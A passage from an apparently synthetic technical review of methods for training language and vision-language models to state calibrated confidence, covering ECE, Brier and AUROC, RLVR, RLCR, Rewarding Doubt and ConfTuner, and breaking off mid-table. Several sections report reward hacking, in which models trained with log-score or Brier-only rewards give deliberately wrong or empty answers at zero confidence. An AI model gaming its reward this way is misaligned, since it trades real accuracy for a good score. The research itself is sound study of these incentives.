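# Training language and vision-language models to state calibrated confidence, and to say whether an error comes from seeing, reasoning or knowing

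## What stated confidence is and how it is measured

A language model can write, next to an answer, how likely that answer is to be right, as in "Lisbon. Confidence: 90%." Researchers call this number verbalised or stated confidence. It is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the answers are right. Of a hundred answers marked 90%, about ninety should be correct. A reader who cannot check an answer, or a program that must decide whether to act on one, often has little other evidence of whether it is right.

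Models do not reliably give calibrated confidence numbers when prompted, so researchers have trained them to do so. Most of this training uses only whether each answer was right. A vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also takes images as input, can be wrong because it misread the image, reasoned badly from a correct reading, or lacked a fact that the question requires. Marking the answer wrong does not distinguish between these causes.

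### Where a confidence number can come from

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every token it might write next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact string. This requires no extra computation from the model, but the result is a poor guide to confidence in a claim that can be worded in many ways. The probability is split among "Lisbon", "It's Lisbon" and "the city of Lisbon", so each may look unlikely even if the claim is not in doubt. Reasoning at length before answering also distorts the probability. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that the answer is usually settled during the reasoning, which inflates the probabilities of the answer tokens that follow.

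Another way to measure confidence is to ask the same question several times and count how often each answer appears. If seven replies in ten give the same answer, the confidence is 70%. This works without access to the model's internals, but it multiplies the computation needed, and if the model makes the same mistake every time, the measured confidence will be 100% even though the answer is wrong.

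Stated confidence needs only one reply and works with any model that writes text, including commercial models that hide their token probabilities. But a stated "80%" is itself generated text, so it need not match the token probabilities or the spread of repeated answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) stress in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can be well calibrated on one of these signals and badly calibrated on another.

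### Early work

Training a model to state a probability goes back to Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. They tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, on 21 types of arithmetic task and measured how often it was right on each subtype. They then trained it further on about 10,000 questions, each paired with GPT-3's own answer and, as the confidence to state, its success rate on that subtype. They conceded that these targets were crude, because "10 × 10 = 100" might be assigned a low confidence merely because GPT-3 failed most two-digit multiplications.

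The model was trained only on addition and subtraction questions, and its skill at stating confidence carried over unevenly to other kinds. On questions with several valid answers, such as naming a prime below 208, the mean squared error between its stated confidence and the outcome was 0.220, compared with 0.374 for the answer's token probability and 0.341 for a constant guess. On multiplication and division, its stated confidence did no better than the constant guess (0.155 against 0.153), and the token probability did better than both, at 0.104.

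Kadavath and colleagues (2022) showed a model its own proposed answer, asked whether it was true, and measured the probability the model assigned to the token "True". This signal is now known as P(True). *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that they found it fairly well calibrated for large models on many single-turn tasks. Xiong and colleagues (2024) studied the confidence that prompting alone could elicit from models whose internals outsiders cannot access. According to *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the stated numbers were often too high, although more capable models tended to be better calibrated.

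### The measures, worked through on ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It states 90% confidence for five of them and gets four right. It states 60% for the other five and gets two right. Overall, its mean confidence is 75% but its accuracy is 60%, so it is overconfident.

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups the answers by stated confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

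$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \rvert$$

The 90% group has an accuracy of 80%, a gap of 0.10. The 60% group has an accuracy of 40%, a gap of 0.20. Each group contains half the answers, so the ECE is 0.15. Real models state many values, so evaluators sort them into bands, often ten of equal width. The ECE changes with the choice of bands, which is a long-standing criticism of the measure.

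The Brier score skips the grouping. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Each of the four right answers at 90% adds 0.01, and the wrong one adds 0.81. Each of the two right answers at 60% adds 0.16, and each of the three wrong ones adds 0.36. The total is 2.25, which divided by the ten answers gives a score of 0.225. The single wrong answer at 90% accounts for more than a third of the total.

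Neither figure directly measures whether the model gives its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. This property is called discrimination, and the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, equal confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 2, so AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

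A second model has the same six right and four wrong answers but states 60% every time. All its answers fall in one group, where confidence equals accuracy, so its ECE is zero. But all 24 pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5. The model is perfectly calibrated by ECE, the most widely quoted measure, but its stated confidence can't be used to tell which answers to doubt. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, and report AUROC alongside ECE because of it. A third model, which keeps the two groups of the original but states 80% and 40%, does well on both measures.

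| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| Always 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 80% and 40% | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |

The Brier score reflects both qualities, as the textbook Murphy decomposition shows. It equals the constant model's score, minus the resolution, plus the average squared calibration gap. The resolution is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall 60%. For the original model, this gives 0.24 − 0.04 + 0.025 = 0.225.

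The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the stated probability is the true one. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 100% gives 0.30 and stating 50% gives 0.25 (lower is better). If the score used the absolute difference instead of the square, stating 70% would give 0.42 on average and stating 100% only 0.30, so exaggerating would improve the expected score. Several training methods base their reward on a proper scoring rule for this reason.

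In real tests too, a model's stated confidence can discriminate fairly well and still be poorly calibrated. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated at least 50% likely to resolve, and then try to resolve them. On the 87 conjectures that remained after an audit, its mean stated probability was 61.7%, but it resolved only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by stating 50% throughout and far worse than the 0.093 for stating 10.3% throughout. Yet its AUROC was 0.714. It resolved 2 of the 42 conjectures it had rated in the fifties and 3 of the 8 it had rated in the eighties. Nine successes give only a rough estimate of how well it ranks conjectures, and its performance on conjectures it rated below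 50% is unknown. A mathematician could have used the stated probabilities to choose which conjectures to try first, but not to predict how many the model would resolve.

Signals with similar ECE can also differ in resolution. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence had an ECE of 0.036 and agreement among repeated samples had 0.043, a difference within the noise, but agreement had more than twice the resolution. The two ECE figures come from different sets of questions, which makes the near-tie less certain. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) found that stated confidence ranked answers better than agreement among ten samples on three of four models, the exception being Gemini 2.5 Flash. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.85, against 0.75 for agreement. Which signal ranks better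 seems to depend on the model and the task.

### Stated confidence in current frontier models

Developers rarely publish these figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Outside tests have given mixed results. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (November 2026) asked models to name the author of a text and state their confidence. Claude Fable 5.2 was underconfident: it was right on 27.0% of the public texts but stated 17.5% on average. When it stated 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time. Gemini 4 Carbon was right on 16.7% and stated 23.0%, and GPT-6.1 Sol was right on 10.9% and stated 13.9%. The task is unusual and every model fails it most of the time, so the results may not carry over to ordinary questions. In *Clean Scores, Buried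 Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested models on questions about financial documents. The slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence between 90 and 100 for all 123 of its answers, averaging 98.5, and was right on 83%. For its answers in the same range, Claude Fable 5 averaged 94.5 and was right on 95%. Sánchez's automatic grader rejected some correct answers for their wording, so the true gap for GPT-5.6 Sol is probably smaller.

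### RLVR and GRPO

Part of the overconfidence may come from the training that makes models good at reasoning. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. The model writes a complete reply, known as a rollout. The program compares the final answer with the known solution and returns a binary correctness label, 1 or 0. That label is the entire reward, and training makes replies that earn a 1 more likely.

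Damani and colleagues object that this reward gives a lucky guess the same score as a sound derivation, and an admission of ignorance the same score as a wrong answer. A model loses nothing by guessing, and any confidence it states has no effect on the reward. They applied RLVR to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. Prompted afterwards for its confidence, the model had an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, which is what a model would get by stating 100% on every question and being right on 63%. ECE had been 0.53 before training, and it fell because accuracy rose towards the stated confidence. On six other sets of questions, where accuracy barely changed, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

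The algorithm behind much of this work is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question it samples a group of rollouts from the current model and gives each a reward. It then converts the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse a rollout did than its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If three of four rollouts are right, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right rollout gets an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. If only one of the four is right, as on a harder question, that rollout gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing. The algorithm then makes the tokens of rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those of rollouts with negative advantages less likely. A clipping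 rule limits how much each update can gain from changing a token's probability.

In this basic form, GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in a rollout. If a VLM describes an image wrongly in its first sentence and then reasons correctly from that description, GRPO lowers the probability of both the description and the reasoning.

### Three kinds of error in one image question

A photograph shows a wall clock labelled "Tokyo", with the short hand just past the 4 and the long hand on the 2. It is afternoon in Tokyo, and the question is what time it is in Delhi. Delhi is three and a half hours behind Tokyo, so the answer is 12:40.

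A VLM that mixes up the clock's two hands reads 2:20 and answers 10:50. This is a perceptual error, because the model misreads the image but uses the right time difference and subtracts it correctly. If the model reads 4:10 and has the right time difference but adds it instead of subtracting, it answers 7:40, which is a reasoning error. If it reads the clock and subtracts correctly but uses an incorrect time difference of three hours, it answers 1:10, which is a knowledge error. The checker returns 0 in all three cases, and a stated confidence of 60% in the whole reply (its overall confidence) would be equally compatible with any of them.

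Each kind of error needs a different fix. A clearer image or an enlarged crop of the clock face may correct the misreading. Reworking the problem will not, because correct subtraction from 2:20 gives 10:50 every time, and ten such replies would look trustworthy because they agree. Reworking is the right fix for 7:40 but not for 1:10, where someone has to look up the time difference. Sánchez similarly argues that when an agent searches through documents, a wrong answer may come from a failed search, evidence the model misinterpreted or a faulty grader, and that better retrieval fixes only the failed search.

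Statisticians have long drawn a coarser distinction, between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense apply to language models. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the input, as with a photograph too blurred for anyone to read, and the sensible response is to decline to answer. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model lacks, and retrieval or further training can reduce it. Standard calibration metrics do not distinguish between them. An error of seeing can involve either kind. In the clock example, a VLM can misread a sharp photograph, and the fault then lies with the model.

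## Rewarding correctness and calibration together: RLCR

RLVR doesn't score the confidence a model states, so the obvious fix is to score it along with the answer. Damani and colleagues do this in Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), presented at ICLR 2026. Later researchers have built on RLCR and used it as a baseline, including for vision-language models.

### Why guessing pays

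Under RLVR, a model with a 10% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.1 for guessing and 0 for writing "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that most popular benchmarks score answers the same way. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

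Rewarding abstention improves calibration only a little. Damani and colleagues tried a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. A model then gains by answering only if its chance of being right is above 50%, but the reward doesn't distinguish a 55% chance from a 95% one. When they prompted the trained model for its confidence, its ECE was 0.31, not much better than the 0.37 under RLVR.

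### The reward and the theorem

In RLCR the model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with that answer, and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Let $c$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

A correct answer receives a reward of 0.99 if the model states 90% confidence and 0.36 if it states 20%. A wrong answer receives −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.04 at 20%.

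It is not obvious that this is safe. A model can be perfectly calibrated by giving answers it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence in them, so the second term might tempt it to give up accuracy. Damani and colleagues proved that it does not. For this particular reward the proof is short. Since $c$ is either 0 or 1, $c^2 = c$, and the reward simplifies to $2qc - q^2$. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

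$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 2qp - q^2 = p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

The last term is zero when $q = p$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so the best confidence to state is the true probability. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. For example, an answer with a 60% chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.36, compared with 0.09 for one with a 30% chance. An answer that is certain to be wrong gets 0 when stated with zero confidence, which is less than the expected reward for any answer that has some chance of being correct and is stated with its true probability.

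Without the correctness term, the guarantee no longer holds. The expected Brier reward for an honest model is $-p(1-p)$, which reaches its maximum of zero when an answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. Damani and colleagues applied the Brier reward alone to a model that RLVR had already made accurate. The model soon wrote empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which gave it perfect calibration and zero accuracy.

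Any given answer is either right or wrong, so $p$ has to mean the probability of being right that a predictor with limited information and computing power could reasonably assign. The theorem describes the best behaviour under the reward. Training may not reach it, and some researchers hold that accuracy and calibration conflict in practice. The reward also gives only a weak incentive for exact calibration near the optimum. Stating 90% confidence when the chance of being right is 80% lowers the expected reward by only 0.01, while raising that chance from 80% to 90% increases it by 0.17.

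*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) raises a different concern about RLCR, which gives right and wrong answers the same reward of 0 when the model states zero confidence. This may make learning sensitive to the mix of training questions. The paper proposes a reward that gives every right answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0. In *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) trained models on mathematics with each reward and found little difference in accuracy, which was 72.0% with the proposed reward and 73.1% with RLCR.

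### Why the logarithmic score fails

The logarithmic score is the other standard proper scoring rule. Its penalty is $-\ln q$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. If it replaces the Brier score in the reward, stating the true probability is still best, and the expected reward becomes

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.5$ the expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, earns 0, so the model does better by answering wrongly on purpose. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) put the break-even point at about $p = 0.648$, below which a deliberate wrong answer is the best policy. They also showed that doubling the weight of the Brier score creates the same incentive below $p = 0.5$.

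| Expected reward when confidence is honest | p = 0 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness and Brier score (RLCR) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Correctness and double Brier score | 0 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Correctness and log score | 0 | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Brier score alone | 0 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.09 |

The general condition is that, at every stated confidence, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR meets this condition because a right answer earns $2q$ more than a wrong answer stated at the same confidence. The log score does not meet it. At a stated confidence of 1%, a right answer earns 1 − 4.61 = −3.61, while a wrong one earns −0.01. With a bigger bonus for correctness, wrong answers would still earn more at low enough confidences, because the log penalty for a right answer grows without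 limit as $q$ approaches zero.

Whether models exploit this depends on the task. Damani and colleagues built a toy task in which a model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and predicts the next draw. The model can also answer −1, which is always wrong, with zero confidence. The model trained with the log score answered −1 almost every time and had 0% accuracy, while the one trained with the Brier score reached 34.4% accuracy with an ECE of 0.02. On real questions, however, their log-trained model was only slightly less accurate than the Brier-trained one (59.5% against 62.1%), and they saw no sign of deliberate errors.

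Tan and colleagues found such errors on real questions with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B. They trained it on questions with some of the evidence removed and sorted the test questions by difficulty. With a reward for correctness alone, accuracy was 63% on easy questions and 21% on hard ones. Adding the log score reduced it to 20% and 2%, and some replies were simply "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The double Brier score reduced it to 53% and 10%, while RLCR's reward left it at 63% and 20%. On one set of mathematics problems, the log score and the double Brier score both reduced accuracy to almost nothing. On another, the double Brier score had no visible effect on accuracy and the log score lowered it by only a few points, even on hard problems where, in theory, giving up earns more reward. Tan and colleagues do not establish when the exploit appears. They also found a way to make the log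 score safe, by cutting its weight to about 0.19 and keeping stated confidence between roughly 0.5% and 99.5%.

### How Damani and colleagues tested it

The main experiments train the base Qwen2.5-7B model using GRPO with 32 rollouts per question. Damani and colleagues left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation because they thought this might help the model learn from extreme miscalibration. The RLCR reward also lets GRPO learn from questions that the model never solves, which contribute nothing under RLVR. For example, if a question has four rollouts and all are wrong, the two that state 90% confidence each get a reward of −0.81 and the two that state 20% each get −0.04, so training makes the less confident replies more likely.

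One set of models trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where answering requires facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs mixed in with irrelevant ones. A third of the questions kept both needed paragraphs, a third kept one and a third kept neither. Another set of models trained on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers from the large Big-Math collection. The out-of-domain tests for the HotpotQA models were six sets of questions covering trivia, obscure facts, common sense, graduate-level science and mathematics at two levels.

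Several baselines used the RLVR model's answers but computed confidence separately. One used a classifier, a second 7B model that predicts from the question and the reply whether the answer is right. Another used a probe, a linear model that makes the same prediction from the RLVR model's internal activations. A third used the average probability of the answer's tokens.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Out-of-domain accuracy | Out-of-domain ECE | Out-of-domain AUROC |
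|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLVR with probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 53.9% | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| RLVR with token probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

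RLCR was 0.9 points less accurate on HotpotQA, well within the margin of error of about three points. These HotpotQA figures are for questions that included both needed paragraphs. On held-out questions with paragraphs removed, as in training, ECE fell from 0.54 to 0.08 and accuracy fell from 46.0% to 44.4%, again within the margin of error. The RLVR model almost always stated a confidence between 90% and 100%, while the RLCR model used the whole range.

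RLCR also improves calibration out of domain, but unevenly. MIT EECS's own account of the work, *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, reports that RLCR cut calibration error by up to 90%. That matches the HotpotQA result, but the average error out of domain fell by a little over half. On SimpleQA, the RLCR model was right 12.1% of the time with an ECE of 0.34, so it was still badly overconfident. On the common-sense questions, it was right 91.3% of the time with an ECE of 0.30, which is only possible if it was very underconfident. Its stated confidence seems to have stayed too close to the middle on questions much harder or easier than those it trained on. RLVR's ECE on the common-sense questions was only 0.09, because it states near-certainty everywhere and these questions happen to be easy.

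On mathematics, ECE fell from 0.26 under RLVR to 0.10 under RLCR, with accuracy almost unchanged at 72.7%. The classifier had the same ECE and ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67, but it requires running a second large model.

Most of the improvement comes from the reward, not the written uncertainty analysis. Asking the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its HotpotQA ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the RLCR model skipped its analysis, its ECE was 0.09, and its replies were less than half as long.

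Results on other models vary. On HotpotQA, ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B, which comes from a different developer, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for the newer Qwen3-8B. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study by some of the same researchers, retested RLCR on Qwen3-8B. ECE fell from 0.34 to 0.02 on medical diagnosis but only from 0.56 to 0.53 on short programming tasks, so the reward doesn't produce calibration everywhere, even on the kind of task used in training.

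### A warm-up that cost accuracy

RLCR models often wrote generic analyses of mathematics problems. To improve them, Damani and colleagues added a short phase of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. They took 500 of the base model's solutions, had the larger model DeepSeek-R1 write a step-by-step critique of each, and trained the base model to imitate the result. Calibration improved, with ECE falling from 0.10 to 0.08 in mathematics and from 0.25 to 0.18 out of domain. AUROC in mathematics rose from 0.67 to 0.78.

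But out-of-domain accuracy dropped from 50.9% to 43.8%. Damani and colleagues first suspected that the warm-up had made the model lose knowledge. They then found from the replies that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning but wrote an unrelated number in the answer field, apparently because of its mathematics training. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to put arbitrary numbers there brought accuracy back to 49.8%, with an ECE of 0.21, so most of the loss was a formatting error. Comparisons need to report accuracy alongside calibration, because the warmed-up model looked like the best of the group by ECE alone.

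### One number for every kind of doubt

RLCR's reward depends only on whether the answer was right and what confidence the model stated. If one answer is doubtful because a paragraph is missing and another because the arithmetic is long, and each has a 40% chance of being right, the best confidence to state for both is 40%. Damani and colleagues chose test sets with different sources of uncertainty, and three of their sample replies show how the confidence score combines these sources without distinguishing them.

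The model was asked who won an oceanography prize in 2018, which is an obscure fact. It named the wrong person and stated 25% confidence. When asked for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, with the relevant paragraphs removed, it inferred "French" from his films and stated 40%. The expected answer was "Lithuanian-born French", and an exact-match checker would reject "French", so the same number also includes doubt about wording. The model also had to work out how many different films five friends had watched between them. It answered 71 instead of 63 and stated 60%.

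The written analysis often gives a reason for doubt, which the number does not, but that reason can be wrong. In the film problem, the model had corrected for the five films that everyone watched together but not for those that smaller groups shared, yet the analysis attributed the doubt to an ambiguous phrase in the question. RLCR cannot penalise this error because the reward does not depend on whether the analysis is true.

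The analyses carry some information about whether an answer is right. Damani and colleagues trained classifiers to predict correctness from the replies, after deleting the stated confidence. Small classifiers did better on RLCR replies than on RLVR replies, which contain no analysis, but 7B classifiers did about equally well on both. Damani and colleagues did not test whether the analyses identify the actual cause of an error.

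### The case for a single score

For many decisions, the cause of the model's doubt doesn't matter. A user sets a threshold $t$ for how sure the model must be. Under the scoring rule in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a right answer scores $1 - t$, a wrong one scores $-t$ and an abstention scores 0. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for answering is $p - t$, so it should answer whenever $p$ exceeds $t$, whether its doubt comes from a missing paragraph or a long calculation.

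Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, found a close link between this decision and RLCR. Suppose nobody knows in advance which threshold the user will set, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The system answers whenever $q$ is above $t$. With the payoffs above, its average payoff is

$$\int_0^q (c - t)\,dt = qc - \frac{q^2}{2}$$

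This is half of RLCR's reward, $2qc - q^2$. Training with RLCR therefore amounts to training for good decisions about when to answer, averaged over all levels of caution. This equivalence is the best argument for the design, because it derives the reward from how people will use the score.

Applying a threshold to the model's stated confidence also appears to work better than telling the model the threshold and letting it decide whether to answer. Wu and colleagues trained a model with a different threshold in each prompt, but it abstained about equally often whatever the threshold, and too often even when errors carried no penalty. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), the developers of the RiskEval test likewise found that models hardly changed how often they abstained when told of different penalties. Applying a threshold to the models' stated confidence afterwards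 gave better results.

Voting among several replies also needs only the probability. If three replies give one answer at 30% each and two give another at 80% each, a plain majority picks the first, while adding up the confidences picks the second by 1.6 to 0.9. Damani and colleagues found that this weighted vote was more accurate than either a plain majority or the single most confident reply, averaged over HotpotQA and the six out-of-domain sets. Puri and colleagues extended the idea by training a model to list several answers in one reply, each with the chance that it is right, as in "tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30%, bronchitis 30%".

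A well-calibrated single confidence score can still fail when users tolerate few errors. Rodriguez and Rohrbach measured how many answers a user could accept, taking the most confident first, while keeping errors among them to 5%. After RLCR training on mathematics, a user could accept 0.8% of answers to mathematics problems. Their own method, CARE, raised this to 42.4% with the same overall accuracy. For models trained on HotpotQA and tested on other subjects, the share was 12.3% with RLCR and 23.6% with CARE. CARE pools the answers to many questions and finds the confidence cut-off that would keep errors within a given tolerance. It then rewards right answers with confidence above the cut-off and wrong answers with confidence below it. It also rewards variety in the stated confidence values.

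RLCR's expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true probability, so its weakness can't be due only to rewards that push every confidence towards 0 or 1, as Rodriguez and Rohrbach suggest. Two other causes seem at least as likely. The first is that models tend to state round numbers. If the highest confidence a model states is 90% and a tenth of those answers are wrong, no cut-off can meet a 5% error tolerance. The second is that the squared penalty gives little incentive to separate 90% from 95%, since stating one when the other is correct lowers the expected reward by only 0.0025.

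CARE still produces one number per answer, so it would not show that the oceanography question required a web search and the film problem required redoing the subtraction.

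## Training confidence apart from the answer: Rewarding Doubt, ConfTuner and DCPO

RLCR trains the answer and the stated confidence with a single reward, so it needs a scoring rule that never gives a higher reward for a deliberately wrong answer. Rewarding Doubt and ConfTuner train only the confidence, using models that have already learned to answer. DCPO trains both in the same run but applies one reward to the answer and another to the confidence.

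### Rewarding Doubt: a fixed answer and a logarithmic score

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) splits each training reply into two steps. The model first answers the question. Then, with the question and answer as a fixed prompt, it gives only its confidence, as a whole number from 0 to 10. The reward is the log score alone, which is $\ln q$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, where $q$ is the confidence divided by 10.

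This reward would make accuracy collapse if it also trained the model's answers. When Tan and colleagues used the log score alone in joint training, accuracy fell below 0.1% on all four of their datasets.

With the answer fixed, nothing the model writes can change the probability $p$ that the answer is right. The expected reward is

$$p\ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

The derivative of the expected reward with respect to $q$ is $p/q - (1-p)/(1-q)$, which is zero only at $q = p$. The second derivative is negative everywhere, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating the true probability. Because the answer is fixed, the model can't gain by switching to one that is certain to be wrong, as it could in joint training. Any proper scoring rule would be just as safe, and a bonus for correctness would make no difference because it wouldn't depend on the stated confidence.

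The log score penalizes false certainty more heavily than the Brier score does. Since $\ln 0$ is undefined, Bani-Harouni and colleagues keep $q$ between 0.001 and 0.999. A wrong answer is penalized by 6.91 at a confidence of 10 but only 2.30 at 9. Stating 10 instead of 9 raises the expected score only if the answer has more than a 97.8% chance of being right. Under the Brier score, the break-even point is 95%.

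Rewarding Doubt trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, using PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that predates GRPO. It compared the trained model with the untrained model, agreement among ten samples, and a probe of the model's internal activations.

| Method on TriviaQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, untrained | 0.346 | 0.586 | 63.1% |
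| Agreement among ten samples | 0.113 | 0.821 | 62.2% |
| Probe | 0.019 | 0.817 | 59.3% |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.023 | 0.859 | 63.1% |

The probe's accuracy differs because its prompt asks for an answer without a confidence. Before training, the model mostly stated a confidence of 8 or above, but afterwards it used a wider range.

Holding the answer fixed removes the incentive to answer badly, but the same weights produce both the answer and the confidence, so training the confidence could still change the answers. There was little sign of this on four other models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, where accuracy changed by between −1.7 and +1.4 points. Calibration improved on all four, but unevenly. ECE fell to 0.03 on Llama-3.1-8B but only to 0.15 on Qwen2.5-3B, and the probe had a lower ECE on all four.

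The trained model did better than the probe on unfamiliar questions. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, its ECE was 0.11, compared with 0.21 for the probe and 0.45 for the untrained model. On common-sense questions, ECE did not improve (0.29, against 0.28 before training), although AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. Bani-Harouni and colleagues also trained a model on QAMPARI, where each question has several right answers and the model states a confidence for each, and ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.08.

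Each training run took seven days on one GPU.

### ConfTuner: learning from every confidence the model could have stated

Reinforcement learning is an indirect way to train a model to state its confidence. The model samples one confidence value and receives a score for it. As Wang and colleagues point out, it learns only from the values it samples. But the model computes a probability for every value it might write, and *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses all of these probabilities at once in ordinary supervised training.

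The model answers a question and writes "Confidence:". The training program reads the scores, called logits, that the model gives to the possible confidence tokens, which stand for evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. It converts these scores into probabilities $w_0, \dots, w_N$ that add up to 1. With $y$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is the Brier score averaged over the tokens:

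$$L = \sum_{i=0}^{N} w_i\left(y - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2$$

Suppose there are only three tokens, 0%, 50% and 100%, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If the answer is wrong, the squared errors are 0, 0.25 and 1, so the loss is

$$0.1 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 0.25 + 0.6 \times 1 = 0.675$$

Training shifts each token's logit in proportion to p × (loss − error), where p is the token's probability. If the answer is wrong, the shifts are +0.07 for 0%, +0.13 for 50% and −0.20 for 100%, multiplied by the learning rate. Although 0% would have been the better guess, the 50% token gains most at first because it starts with more probability. If the answer is right, the loss is 0.175, and the 100% token's logit rises while the other two fall.

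For answers that each have a 70% chance of being right, the average squared error is 0.70 for the 0% token, 0.25 for the 50% token and 0.30 for the 100% token. The expected loss is a weighted average of the three, so it is lowest when the model puts all its probability on 50%, the available value closest to 70%. Li and colleagues proved this for any number of evenly spaced tokens. A fully trained model would therefore put all its probability on one number rather than express doubt by spreading it between 0% and 100%.

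They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA and tested them on that dataset and four others that cover school mathematics, trivia, implicit reasoning and common misconceptions. The figures below are averages over all five datasets.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
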